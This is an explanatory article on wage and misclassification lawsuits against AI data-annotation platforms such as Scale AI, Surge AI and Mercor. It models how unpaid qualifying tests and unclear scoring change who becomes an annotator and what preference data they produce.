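In the largest known settlement, *McKinney v. Scale AI* in San Francisco, Scale AI and the other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million over claims of unpaid wages and expenses, while denying that they broke the law. The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a post by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees. The court gave preliminary approval but had not ruled on final approval by 17 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos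 y abogados* (2026). Lawyers' fees may take up to about $4.2 million of the settlement.

A settlement doesn't establish whether the claims were right, and these accounts of the case don't mention qualifying tests. The lawsuit described in the Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025) is more relevant because it alleges that annotators had to complete unpaid training and faced nearly impossible time limits. Surge AI didn't respond to the newspaper. In Texas, *White v. Mercor* makes a similar claim about employment status and alleges that Mercor deducted hours before paying people.

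The US Department of Labor investigated Scale AI, its staffing partner HireArt and Upwork over possible violations of federal wage law, but dropped the case in May 2025, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*. A Scale AI spokesperson told Gazetteer SF that the company works hard to pay people fairly and that their feedback is overwhelmingly positive.

Quality control may affect these cases. As King & Siegel explain, California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that she is free from its control, that her work is outside its usual business, and that she runs an independent business doing the same kind of work. A company that sets the accepted answers, scores workers against them and suspends those who fall short may find it harder to prove that they are free from its control.

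### How unpaid tests change the pool

An unpaid test costs more to someone who could be earning money elsewhere. Suppose a test takes two hours and leads to work at $15 an hour, the median wage in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey. An applicant breaks even if the hours of paid work she expects after passing equal

(2 × value of her time) / [chance of passing × (15 − value of her time)]

where the value of her time is what she could otherwise earn in an hour.

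| Value of her time | 20% chance of passing | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 an hour | 5 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| $12 an hour | 40 hours | 16 hours | 9 hours |
| $14 an hour | 140 hours | 56 hours | 31 hours |

One advantage of unpaid tests, as the table shows, is that they discourage people who are unlikely to pass. But they discourage people with other options even more. A strong applicant who could earn $14 an hour elsewhere needs to expect 31 hours of work to make the test worthwhile, while a weak applicant whose time is worth $5 an hour needs to expect only 5 hours. To discourage weak applicants properly, unpaid tests also require people to know how likely they are to pass, which is hard when the platform doesn't explain what it is testing.

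Paying applicants for the test costs little if many of them pass and then stay. At $15 an hour, a two-hour test costs $30 per applicant, or $60 per person admitted if half pass. Spread over 200 hours of work, that adds 30 cents an hour. A company that accepts 1% to 2% of applicants would spend $1,500 to $3,000 on tests per person admitted, so it would need a much shorter first stage.

Uncertainty can also drive out skilled people who have already passed. A communications expert whom Bianet calls Victoria got through an automated interview and initially worked 20 hours a week. Then the client cut the time allowed for each task, the number of workers tripled, and she got only three hours of work in her last two weeks. She had other ways to earn a living, and left after a little over two months to look for something more reliable.

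People who need to work from home may have fewer alternatives. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 34% of respondents reported a disability, and many people valued being able to set their own hours. Strict time limits and interviews that score speech could exclude some of the people for whom this work matters most, and the preference data would then lack what they would have noticed in responses.

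These are reasons to expect unpaid and unclear tests to change the pool of annotators, but neither the survey nor Bianet's interviews measured how many people leave because of such tests. A platform could find out by paying a randomly chosen half of its applicants for the test and comparing who in each half finishes it, who passes and who is still working three months later.

Unclear scoring may also change the answers of annotators who stay. An annotator who fears suspension and doesn't know why her last answer failed has good reason to choose the response she thinks the reviewer wants. That is useful if the project's designers want her to imitate them, but if they want her own preferences, the data will contain her guesses about someone else's instead.
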